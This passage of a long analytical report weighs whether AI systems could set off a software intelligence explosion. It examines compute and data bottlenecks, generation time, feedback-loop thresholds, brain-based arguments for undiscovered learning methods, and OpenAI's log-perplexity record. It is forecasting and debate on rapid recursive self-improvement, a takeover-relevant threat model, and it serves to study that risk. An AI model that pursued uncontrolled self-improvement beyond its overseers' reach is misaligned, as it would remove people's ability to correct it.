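Whitfill and Wu then repeated the analysis, replacing raw compute with the number of near-full-size experiments a company could afford. These experiments keep getting more expensive because the largest models keep growing. With this change, σ fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more large experiments. More efficient algorithms don't help, because they make the experiments and the leading model cheaper by the same factor, and the company then trains a bigger leading model, which requires bigger experiments.

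If the second estimate is right, an explosion could happen only if ideas got *easier* to find as software improved. Human researchers could then set one off without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Both estimates rest on only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, because their only source was one press report about OpenAI's spending. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. An incorrect ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if the true ratio changed over the years, the second estimate could be badly wrong, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge.

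The disagreement is over how much small experiments reveal about large models. Developers already use them to make some predictions. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size were just as informative, a company could run a thousand times as many useful experiments. But that gain would come only once. To prevent compute from becoming a bottleneck again, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments, and nobody knows how much they can improve.

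Ho and Whitfill consider a case between the two estimates, with σ equal to 1. In this case, more researchers always help, but adding only researchers works less well than adding compute as well. When compute makes up two-thirds of the research input, a fixed stock of chips cuts r to a third of its value. Their central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 fall to between 0.4 and 0.6, well below the threshold.

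Even so, a compute bottleneck wouldn't necessarily keep progress slow. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson considers a mild form of complementarity, with σ at about 0.83. Under the standard formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then speed up software progress at most about 30 times. That limit would prevent endless acceleration, but a decade of software progress would still take only four months.

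### Ideas that work only at large scale

Compute could also hold AI back at the last step, when a company trains the finished model. Before transformers arrived in 2017, many language models used a design called the LSTM, which processes text one piece at a time. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained both designs at various sizes and compared how much compute each needed to predict text equally well. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer at an easy level of accuracy, 29 times as much at a harder level, and about 77 times as much at the amounts of compute typical of 2017.

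So the transformer was useful to someone with a few chips, but far more useful to someone with thousands. By contrast, the choice of optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training, made about the same difference at every scale.

Cunningham and colleagues report that Gundlach estimates overall pretraining efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year for small models, doubling about every 20 months, and 2.5-fold a year for the largest, doubling about every 9 months. Some of the seemingly steady progress in software may therefore have depended on companies buying more chips every year.

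This is a serious problem for a software-only explosion, in which the number of chips hardly changes. Davidson, who generally expects an explosion, accepts that software progress might be half as fast if training compute were held constant. That would halve r, lowering Ho and Whitfill's central estimates to between 0.6 and 0.95. Davidson thinks this could "very plausibly" block an explosion.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a simple formula, in which C is the capability of the AI, A the quality of its algorithms and T the compute available for training:

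C = min(A, T) · T

Better algorithms help only until A reaches T. After that, C stays at T² however much the algorithms improve, and further progress requires more chips.

They also reply, reasonably, that developers may have found so many methods that suit large models because they were building ever larger models. Developers had little reason to look for methods that make the most of a fixed amount of compute. An AI that had to improve itself on fixed compute would look for those methods, as university researchers with few chips already do to some extent. It is hard to say how many such methods exist, because no leading company has spent years looking for them without adding chips.

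### Four worries about data

Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that, after 2028, text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of AI progress. Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, responds to four worries that a shortage of data could stop an intelligence explosion in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026).

Davidson argues that AI would first become superhuman at AI research, where the work happens on computers and the company can study every failure. It would then invent a way of learning that needs far fewer examples. This is his reply to the many people who expect AI to need millions of examples of every job before it can do them all, which could take decades to collect. He argues that learning methods carry over to new fields much better than trained models do. For example, the program that learned chess can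 also learn Go, although a network trained on chess is useless at Go.

That answer assumes that an explosion in AI research can get started, but past progress has relied on rapidly growing amounts of training data. Davidson replies that software progress means getting the same abilities from less compute and less data. A company can also run thousands of experiments on the same text, so experiments don't use up data.

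The reply is weaker if much of what researchers call algorithmic progress came from better data. Cunningham and colleagues quote the AI researcher Beren Millidge as arguing that most of it did. Companies have improved their data by filtering out rubbish, paying experts to demonstrate their work and building training exercises from software that people wrote. These methods all draw on knowledge that people already have. To go beyond the best people, AI would have to produce better data than any that exists.

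Davidson agrees that this would be harder and would slow an explosion down. But he thinks it would slow every step by about the same factor, so each step would still be quicker than the one before. In Chan and colleagues' example, if every doubling took 50% longer, the tenfold speed-up would arrive after about 26 months instead of 17.

The argument depends on the handicap staying roughly constant, but it would grow if good data became harder to produce at each new level of ability. In the same example, growth of about 31% with each doubling would cancel the acceleration. There is little evidence either way, since AI companies have only recently begun producing data beyond the human level, and mostly in fields with a verifier.

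The fourth worry is that an AI would have too little training data about its own inventions. Today's models have learned a great deal about transformers from the millions of explanations, forum answers and programs that people have written involving them. No such writing will exist for a replacement that an AI has just invented. A company could add the AI's own paper on the new technique to the training data, but current models learn poorly from a single explanation. An AI might therefore fall behind human researchers in working with its own inventions, even if it matches them on existing techniques.

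Davidson calls this the *paradigm tax*. An AI could generate millions of worked examples of the new technique to learn from, although models often learn less from text that AI has written than from human text. It could also avoid unfamiliar techniques, but then it might miss the best ones. The tax disappears once somebody finds a way for AI to learn a new idea from a few examples. Davidson would be surprised if all these data problems together made an explosion take more than twice as long.

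He is less confident about the period before an explosion. Companies have plenty of programming data but much less that shows good research taste, and a model that learns one research skill by reinforcement learning may not become much better at the others. If so, companies may have to build separate training exercises for most research skills, which could significantly delay full automation.

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, thinks the delay would continue after that. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, he argues that AI research consists of many skills that people learn only through experience, such as coordinating dozens of projects or running an enormous computing cluster. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads, and some doesn't exist at all because nobody has done the necessary studies, so even a better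 learning method would have no data to learn it from.

Companies could start recording their experts at work. Reed expects they would need months of recordings, the first attempt would fail, and they would then have to work out how to use this new kind of data. Many small delays could add up to several years. He also doubts an automated researcher would be as good at inventing whole new approaches as at everything else.

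Some of Reed's examples concern chip manufacturing, which a software-only explosion doesn't need. His argument is stronger for decisions a company makes only a few times a year, such as how to set up its largest training run, because there are very few examples to learn from and each is expensive to produce. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds training exercises for AI developers, told Transformer about a similar shortage that already exists. Exercises on resisting hackers need top security testers, and only a limited number are available to hire.

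Davidson and Reed both expect that new ways of learning will be necessary and that missing data will cause delays. They mainly disagree about whether an AI that is very good at research could find those new ways in months. That speed would depend on abilities that no AI has yet shown.

### Waiting for results

In Chan and colleagues' example, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks, but a large training run currently takes three months or more. A company could sometimes avoid a new run by improving the same model with repeated post-training. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson add that more efficient algorithms could make both experiments and training runs progressively shorter.

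A company can't use the full gain both to shorten training and to improve the model, though. If new methods cut the compute needed for training to a tenth, it can train an equally good model in about nine days or a much better one in three months. The shorter run would keep the cycle fast but give up some of the improvement in the next model.

Having millions of researchers doesn't help much if they have to wait for each other. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory. No number of engineers can double its output in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, usually several times over. The growth equation has no such limit, so it allows progress at any speed if there are enough researchers.

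Trammell suggests that research is limited either by the number of researchers or by the tools for dividing up and recombining their work, whichever is scarcer. Methods for managing teams of AI agents are one such tool. If these tools improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual predictions hold. If they improve more slowly, an explosion could take longer, or there could be steady growth at a higher rate instead.

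A new copy of an AI model needs no training period and can share everything it knows with other copies. But copies also tend to have the same blind spots. Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed about it.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test that gives a rough idea of how quickly AI agents run out of useful things to do. The agents had to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Human contributors said that each 1% improvement cost about $2,500 of labour. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress had roughly levelled off by the time the run had cost a few thousand dollars. This result comes from a single run, so it may not be typical, and newer models may keep finding improvements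 for longer. But it suggests that doubling the budget for AI agents that do research may add much less than doubling the number of human researchers.

The time between rounds of improvement also affects the mathematics, because the growth equation assumes that every improvement speeds up research immediately. In Chan and colleagues' example, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings would fit into about 19 months. Nobody expects software to become infinitely good, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives one reason it couldn't.

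An AI has to finish building its successor before the successor can help with the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the *generation time*. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined in 1985 that AI would double the speed of computers in two years, then in one year, then in six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... = 4 years

Infinitely many rounds fit into four years only because each takes half as long as the one before. If no round could take less than a week, only a limited number would fit into any period, so progress would stay finite however large each improvement was. Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely. He expects growth to speed up as machines replace people, settle at a fast but steady percentage rate, and eventually level off.

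The steady rate could still be extremely fast. If each round took a month and doubled the efficiency of the software, a year would bring a 4,096-fold improvement. At today's pace of one doubling every 4.5 months, the yearly improvement is about sixfold. Ord's argument rules out infinite progress, which few people expected, but it doesn't rule out AI far surpassing people within a year. Whether that happens depends much more on where the levelling off begins. It could begin early if today's chips, neural networks or training data turn out to have low limits.

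### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues ask when progress in AI would become self-sustaining, meaning that it would keep accelerating even if a company stopped adding people and chips. Their condition follows an improvement around the loop:

(return to research) × (how much better AI boosts research) × (how much better software boosts AI) > 1

They set the return to research at about 1, because research effort and software efficiency have both been roughly tripling each year. They measure AI ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index and put the last term at 6.5, so tripling software efficiency raises a model's score by about 7 points. The middle term must then be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index has to make research at least 15% more productive.

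Hardly anyone has measured this directly, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI may not have been speeding up programmers at all. If researchers had since become four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported in their survey, the gain per point would be:

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

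That is 9% per point, below the threshold. The more plausible uplift of 1.5 to 3 times gives 3% to 7%. Research productivity would have had to grow roughly tenfold over those 16 points to reach the threshold.

This is decent evidence that progress wasn't self-sustaining over that period as a whole, but the average may hide a recent change. If the entire fourfold gain had come in the last 8 points, it would have been 19% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, and Chan and colleagues think the newest systems are probably approaching the threshold.

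The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency triples each year, but they also list an estimate of tenfold a year, which covers post-training as well as pretraining. If that estimate is right and research effort still triples, the return to research would be about 2.1 instead of 1, and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point. The fourfold uplift would then be enough, and a threefold one would fall just short. The public data are too poor to show whether the companies are above or below the threshold, even before considering whether AI progress has recently sped up.

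The condition also leaves out money. Better AI brings in more revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues expect this wider loop to be slower, but through it a company short of compute can buy more. Money can't always buy compute quickly, though. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

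Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not produce an AI that outpaces people at everything. The acceleration needs only the abilities that improve AI software, such as programming and designing experiments with a clear score. Cunningham and colleagues think it more likely that these abilities and mathematics would accelerate first, while progress in messier fields stayed slow. Ord makes a related point about efficiency, that with today's methods an AI with unlimited compute might still do poorly at work where no program can judge the results.

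## Could an undiscovered learning method do far more with far less?

Nearly all the evidence about shortages of compute and data comes from systems that learn much like today's language models. A different method might need far less of both. The best reason to think one exists is the human brain, which can learn to do original science while running on about 20 watts. It is much harder to tell whether anyone could find such a method by 2031, and how far one group could get with it before others caught up.

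### How much less the brain uses

A person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in roughly 200 million by the age of 18. Companies train leading language models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel uses these figures to compare the *sample efficiency* of people and models, meaning how little data each needs to learn a skill. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens gets about 100,000 times as much text as a person, and one trained on 200 trillion gets a million times as much. Some families talk several times as much as others, but that difference is tiny compared with the gap between people and models.

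The gap in compute is much less certain. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith guessed that about 10¹⁵ operations a second would probably be enough to match the brain, with a plausible range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Eighteen years is about 5.7 × 10⁸ seconds, so growing up takes roughly:

10¹⁵ × 5.7 × 10⁸ ≈ 6 × 10²³ operations

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, or 35 times the estimate for a childhood. Across Carlsmith's range, the ratio could be as high as 3,500 or as low as a third. The brain is therefore strong evidence that a learner can learn from far less text, but weaker evidence that it can learn with far less computation.

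At 20 watts, a human brain uses about 3,200 kilowatt-hours in 18 years, as much as a 100-megawatt data centre uses in two minutes. Much of that difference may come from the brain's hardware, though, and a better learning method running on ordinary chips wouldn't get that saving.

### Is the comparison fair?

People don't start from nothing, because evolution has shaped the brain for hundreds of millions of years. Patel replies that the human genome is far too small to store anything like a trained model. Its about 3 billion letters fit in less than a gigabyte, while a leading model's parameters take up terabytes. Evolution could have provided good learning rules and useful drives such as curiosity, but most of the detail has to come from experience.

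By adulthood, however, that experience gives people a large head start. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues disguised the ladders, keys, monsters and other familiar objects in a simple video game, and the average time people took to finish it rose from under two minutes to more than twenty. A teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours also draws on 16 years of moving around in the physical world, whereas most AI systems in such comparisons start with random numbers.

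Children also learn from what they see, hear and touch. In 2006, Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated from guinea pigs that each human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. That adds up to about 250 terabytes by the age of 12, more than all the text a language model is trained on. But most of this information is repetitive, and people can do without a lot of it. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months and still graduated from college. Patel makes the same point about blind and deaf people in general. The extra sensory data therefore probably doesn't explain most of the gap.

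Another possible explanation is size. The brain has around 100 trillion connections, perhaps 20 times as many as a leading model has parameters, and bigger models learn more from the same text. DeepMind's 2022 *Chinchilla* study put this into a formula, in which N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A and B are constants:

loss = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

If a company divides its compute optimally between model size and data, the middle term is about 0.82 times the last one. An infinitely large model would eliminate the middle term, so the last term could grow 1.82-fold without raising the loss. The data could then shrink by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Companies often train smaller models on more data than is optimal under this formula, so they might save somewhat more. The saving would still be far less than 100,000-fold, as Patel points out.

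The gap can be much smaller when people and neural networks learn under similar conditions. In *Comparing Supervised Learning Dynamics*, Huber, Mast and Wichmann (2024) gave both the same images and feedback in a classification task, and tried to match their starting points. The networks were about as data-efficient as the people. However, the networks first learned what was specific to the training images and only later generalized to new ones, while people generalized almost immediately.

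The difference may be greatest for long tasks. A verifier that only reports success or failure provides at most one bit of information, however long the attempt. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* suggests that a model may write about a million tokens while attempting a task that takes a person an hour and a half. The model would then receive at most one bit per million tokens. A person who fails at such a task can usually work out which step went wrong, and so learns much more from the attempt.

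Together, these corrections shrink the gap a lot for some tasks but probably don't close it. Patel notes that even a fully pretrained model needs hundreds of experts and a huge number of practice tasks to learn a new professional skill. A programmer can learn a second programming language with far fewer teachers.

### A small group and a few chips

Steven Byrnes (2025), an AI safety researcher who studies neuroscience, makes the boldest argument from the brain in *Foom & Doom 1*. ("Foom" is slang for a sudden leap to superintelligence.) He takes the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer of about 100 million similar units, to be one general learning algorithm that starts out almost blank. The instructions for building it have to fit in the genome, and not much evolution separates us from chimpanzees. Yet people with the same brain design invented farming, computers and rockets. Byrnes concludes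 that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered.

He thinks language models don't have it, because nearly all their power comes from imitating human writing. Children can do more than imitate. When schools in Nicaragua brought together deaf children who shared no language, the children created a new sign language with its own grammar.

Byrnes guesses that a brain-like system could learn to human level, from scratch, with a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-4. That would be about 2 × 10²² operations. Ten of Nvidia's H100 chips, each doing roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, would do that many in about three weeks, and tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford them. The guess implies that the brain does only about 35 trillion operations a second, which is near the bottom of Carlsmith's range. Byrnes says the guess rests on his opinions about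 how the brain works, and he doesn't defend it in the essay.

He then argues that reaching human level would be the hard part. A system that got there without copying people could keep improving, as AlphaZero did at chess, and its makers could enlarge it, speed it up and copy it. He expects going from a seemingly irrelevant method to superintelligence to take at most 30 person-years of research and two calendar years. This wouldn't require AI to improve itself, although self-improvement could make it happen even faster.

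The first step of the argument is the strongest. Even if only 1% of the genome's 750 megabytes described how the brain learns, that would be 7.5 megabytes, or about 190,000 lines of code. A company could write a program that long, but it isn't obvious that a few people could do it in a year. Neuroscientists also disagree about what each layer of the cortex does, and some researchers think language models have already captured much of how the cortex works.

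Events have weakened another of Byrnes's predictions. He expected language models to help with the search for a new method only in the way that Google or a programming tool does. He used the Riemann hypothesis, which was then unsolved, to show that a valuable answer can stay hidden just because it is hard to find. Seventeen months later, Levent Alpöge proved it with the help of an internal AI model at Anthropic, and several independent checkers accepted the Lean proof. Byrnes's general point about hard problems still stands, but AI now looks more likely to be a major contributor to the next learning method.

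### Would a weaker version come first?

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, set out the standard objection to sudden leaps in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. Before anyone builds a machine that does a valuable job extremely well, somebody normally builds one that does it less well. People pay for the worse machine, which attracts competitors and investment in improving it. Christiano therefore expected the world economy to double within four years before it ever doubled within one. Doubling takes more than twenty years at recent growth rates, so a four-year doubling would give people plenty of warning.

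Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with a lot of money at stake. His exceptions include wheeled suitcases, bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. His better reply is that a weak version of a brain-like method might exist for years without attracting interest, because language models would outperform it at every useful task.

A small team did something like this in 2012, when neural networks were out of fashion. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto entered a network called AlexNet in a public contest to recognise objects in photographs. They had trained it in under a week on two cheap gaming graphics cards. Its error rate on the contest's main measure was about 15%, while the runner-up's was 26%. But the method didn't stay exclusive to them, since other groups adopted it within months, and many researchers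 worked for about three more years before networks matched people on that test.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research develops Christiano's argument in a comment on Byrnes's essay. He expects the first working version of a new method to be inefficient and to need a giant data centre, with only later versions able to run on a gaming card. He thinks that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on such a card, somebody would use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. Developers could also combine an early version with a language model, which would make progress smoother. He adds that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet that core took many years of research to develop.

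Greenblatt's objection seems right about what is most likely to happen, because companies already own giant data centres and would have strong reason to use them. But it is less reassuring about secrecy, because the weaker version that has to come first could be developed inside one company without outsiders noticing. GCHQ's invention of public-key cryptography, for example, went unnoticed for years.

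### One big idea or thousands of small ones

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008. Yudkowsky thought that a few deep insights could let one project race ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson thought that most economic progress comes from many small improvements, and that even a famous invention becomes valuable only after thousands of others make it practical. Because groups copy, buy and sell these improvements, he argued, a team with one brilliant idea still depends on everyone else's. He expected AI to advance in the same way, with much of its ability coming from accumulated knowledge rather than clever design.

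The record since then supports each of them in part. Much of AI's ability has come from huge amounts of human writing and expert-made data, as Hanson expected, and rivals have usually caught up within months. But a few ideas produced most of the gains in the core learning algorithm. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* could trace less than a tenfold gain in efficiency to the innovations it tested at small scale, out of an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Most of the rest depended on scale. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core algorithm since 2018, after the transformer was introduced, added up to only about a tenfold gain.

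Byrnes takes this as a hint that researchers quickly get close to the best a given approach can do. If so, a new approach might also reach its limit quickly, and that limit might be very high. He admits that the analogy is weak evidence and that he has no experience training language models. The transformer is also a poor example of a secret leap. It was one large idea from one small team, but Google published it, and getting from there to ChatGPT took five years and much more compute.

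### Is there a general method to find?

François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, argued in 2017 that an intelligence explosion is impossible. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems, and concluded that intelligence is always specialised. He argued that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive, and that a child who grows up without other people doesn't develop normal human abilities. Most of our intelligence, he wrote, is in our civilisation's books, tools and institutions, so neither a brilliant brain nor an AI would achieve much on its own.

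Yudkowsky answered him point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded.) The theorem gives equal weight to every possible world, including worlds without any patterns, and ours is full of them. He illustrated this with a rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives:

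chance that the next flip is heads = (M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Before any flips, this comes to one half. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it is about two-thirds. The rule starts with no assumption about which way the coin is biased, yet it soon does nearly as well as a forecaster who knew the bias from the start. It misses other patterns, such as strict alternation, which a person would spot at once. So one learner can be more general than another in any world with patterns, even though neither is perfectly general.

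Yudkowsky also pointed out that Chollet's argument would rule out humans becoming far more capable than chimpanzees, since chimpanzees depend on their environment too. An AI does need some experience, but Chollet hadn't shown that it needs decades of it. AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero, surpassed human knowledge of Go in three days without studying any human games.

The reply answers the objection based on the theorem, but its Go example is weaker than it seems. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in those three days. A person who played ten games a day for 40 years would play about 146,000. The program needed much more experience than a human champion, and it learned quickly because a computer can simulate Go very fast. Chollet's point about the environment is still a good one for work that nobody can simulate, such as running a hospital. A learner as sample-efficient as a person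 would need much less experience of such work, which is one reason an undiscovered method would matter so much.

### What the brain can't tell us

The brain proves that general learning from little data is possible, but not that the method is short, that it would run well on our chips, or that one group could find it before the others. Such proofs can come long before a working machine. People watched birds fly for thousands of years before the Wright brothers flew a heavier-than-air machine in 1903, and its wings didn't flap. The Sun proves that nuclear fusion can release enormous amounts of energy, but engineers still haven't built a fusion power station.

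It is also little help in predicting dates. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power and predicted that AI would match it by about 2010. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky imagines arguing with Moravec and his successors. He objects that the compute an AI needs depends on the method, so forecasters who don't know the method can't derive a date from biology. He parodies their reasoning by arguing that, because the brain runs on 20 watts, AI should arrive when we have 20-watt computers.

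Yudkowsky's main target was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, which estimated the cost of training a brain-sized network with roughly known methods. According to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors*, the report gave a 10% chance of "transformative AI" by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. Yudkowsky thought these dates were too late, partly because new methods would make the old calculations irrelevant. Alexander writes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) that the 2050s no longer seem plausible, but that the report was right about much else, including how far scaling up models would go. So Yudkowsky was probably right about the dates, but progress since then has come mainly from scaling up and extending known methods, which doesn't support the theory that a completely new one was about to appear.

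Alexander offers a cruder forecast in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). It uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. If the last comparable breakthrough was a years ago, the chance of another within t years is:

t / (t + a)

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, and modern deep learning was about sixteen. Based on those ages, the chance of another advance as big as the transformer in the next five years is 36%, and the chance of one as big as deep learning is 24%. But neither advance let AI learn from as little data as a child does. If an idea that would is as rare as the neural network, which is about 70 years old, the chance falls to 7%.

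These percentages depend almost entirely on which past discovery we choose for comparison. Alexander thinks progress will be faster than the rule implies, because there are many more researchers than before and AI can now help them. Byrnes guessed in June 2025 that the next method would take 5 to 25 years, so only the earliest part of his range falls before the end of 2031.

### Getting more from less data

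Researchers have used ordinary methods to steadily reduce the amount of data AI systems need to learn. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) found that the amount of play an AI needed to reach a given score on Atari video games was halving every 10 to 18 months. In 2024, the AI system EfficientZero V2 beat a human benchmark on 15 of 26 Atari games after the equivalent of two hours' play. It learned a model of each game and practised inside it. It could still do terribly on games that required a lot of exploration, scoring about 100 points on *Private Eye* against nearly 70,000 for the human.

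If language models improved at Dorner's rate, closing a 100,000-fold gap would take about 17 halvings, or 14 to 25 years. There is no strong reason to expect the same rate for language, but the calculation shows that sample efficiency could reach human levels gradually, without depending on any one discovery.

In 2025 Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford asked how well a language model could do with little text and unlimited compute. They trained models on 200 million tokens, about as many words as a person takes in by adulthood. By repeating the text, discouraging the models from memorising it, and averaging the predictions of several large models, they matched what their ordinary method would achieve with about five times as much data. Also in 2025, Zitong Yang and colleagues trained a model to write new documents related to existing ones, then added the new documents to the training data.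 This gave up to about 60% of the benefit of having 20 times as much original text.

These gains are useful but tiny compared with a factor of 100,000, and both methods save data by using more compute. They are evidence that companies can cope with a shortage of text, but they have little bearing on Byrnes's idea that one method could save both data and compute.

*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2026), by the pseudonymous AI writer Gwern, proposes a method that might do this. It involves training an enormous network on a small, varied and carefully filtered set of data, while changing its parameters in much larger steps than usual. The large steps should push the network out of solutions that depend on memorising and eventually into one that generalises as people do. Nobody has yet shown that this works at scale. Gwern wrote the idea down in April 2024 and made a digital fingerprint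 of the note, which can later prove that the text hasn't changed. A potentially important method can therefore stay in a private file for two years. Gwern also predicts that the network would perform poorly until near the end of training. If so, a weaker version might not look promising enough for anyone to notice.

### Companies looking for another way

Alexander thinks the leading companies won't risk much on new methods while the old one keeps improving. That leaves room for start-ups, and investors have given several of them very large sums before seeing a product.

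The most secretive is Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever and two others started in June 2024. Sutskever had earlier helped create AlexNet and co-found OpenAI. By April 2025 investors valued the new company at about $32 billion. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever said that AI models generalise much worse than people, and that he had ideas about why but couldn't discuss them openly. The company had by then released no model and published no results. He has been right early before, so his view deserves some weight, but an idea that might explain the gap is still far from a working method.

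Flapping Airplanes launched in January 2026 with $180 million to work on training that needs far less data. At launch, it had published no results. Chollet co-founded Ndea in January 2025 to build AI that learns as efficiently as people do, by having neural networks guide a search for short programs that explain a few examples. His best-known contribution so far is ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that tests for this ability, though it helps identify AI's weaknesses more than fix them. He still wants AI to learn more generally, so his old objection to an intelligence explosion is narrower than it first sounds.

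Other founders are working on ideas that are mostly public. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, left Google DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build systems that learn from their own experience instead of human writing. AlphaZero is strong evidence that this approach works in games, where a computer can supply unlimited practice, but it isn't evidence that the approach can learn from little data.

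Yann LeCun left Meta around the end of 2025 to start AMI Labs. He wants AI to learn how the world works mainly from video, by predicting an abstract summary of what will happen next and ignoring details that don't matter. His former team at Meta had already tested this with a system called V-JEPA 2. After learning from more than a million hours of video, it needed only about 62 hours of robot recordings to control robot arms in laboratories it had never seen, where it could pick up and move unfamiliar objects. A person might need close to 62 hours of practice too, but would take more than a century to watch the million hours of video.

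## Is AI progress already faster than known causes explain?

If a company had secretly found a much better way for AI to learn, its models would probably improve faster than its chips, staff and published techniques could explain. Outsiders got two new chances to look for such a gap in November 2026, when OpenAI published a measurement it had kept private for years and METR reported on eleven weeks of research at Anthropic. Progress does seem to have sped up at both companies, but it is much harder to show that ordinary causes can't explain the speedup.

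### OpenAI's log-perplexity record

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that AI's abilities come mostly from one simple process, training a program to predict a very large body of data. Predicting text is equivalent to compressing it, because a program that can guess what comes next needs to store only what it failed to guess. Guessing well can take a lot of understanding. For example, knowing what a piece of software is for helps in predicting the last line of its code.

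Raschka explains log-perplexity with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Doing this for every token in a long text gives:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability of the correct next token)

A token to which the model gave a 50% chance adds 0.69 to the total before averaging, one with a 10% chance adds 2.30, and one with a 100% chance adds nothing.

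OpenAI tested its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and recent models below 0.8. These scores mean that GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a 37% chance and GPT-4 a 40% chance, while a model scoring 0.8 would give it 45%.

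These steps look small, but OpenAI's groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model at about 0.76, or 47%. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, but that is a guess. In a comment quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Yudkowsky points out that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

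*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The fit excludes OpenAI's newest internal model. A fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the old rate and just under one at the new rate. Scaling laws such as the Chinchilla formula instead predict a gradual slowdown, because each further reduction in loss needs more compute than the last.

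### Doubts about the measurement

The sevenfold figure depends partly on how slowly log-perplexity fell before 2026. GPT-4 came out less than four months after ChatGPT launched with GPT-3.5, and its log-perplexity was 0.08 lower. The slow line falls by only about 0.07 in the whole period from late 2022 to February 2026. So the record is a drop, a plateau of almost three years, and another drop. Mowshowitz, who writes Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that GPT-5.2 was barely better on this measure than GPT-4, and that the improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. If the model responsible for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, announced in September 2026, was the one at 0.76, log-perplexity fell by an average of about 0.043 a year between GPT-4's release and that announcement, which is twice the slope of the slow line.

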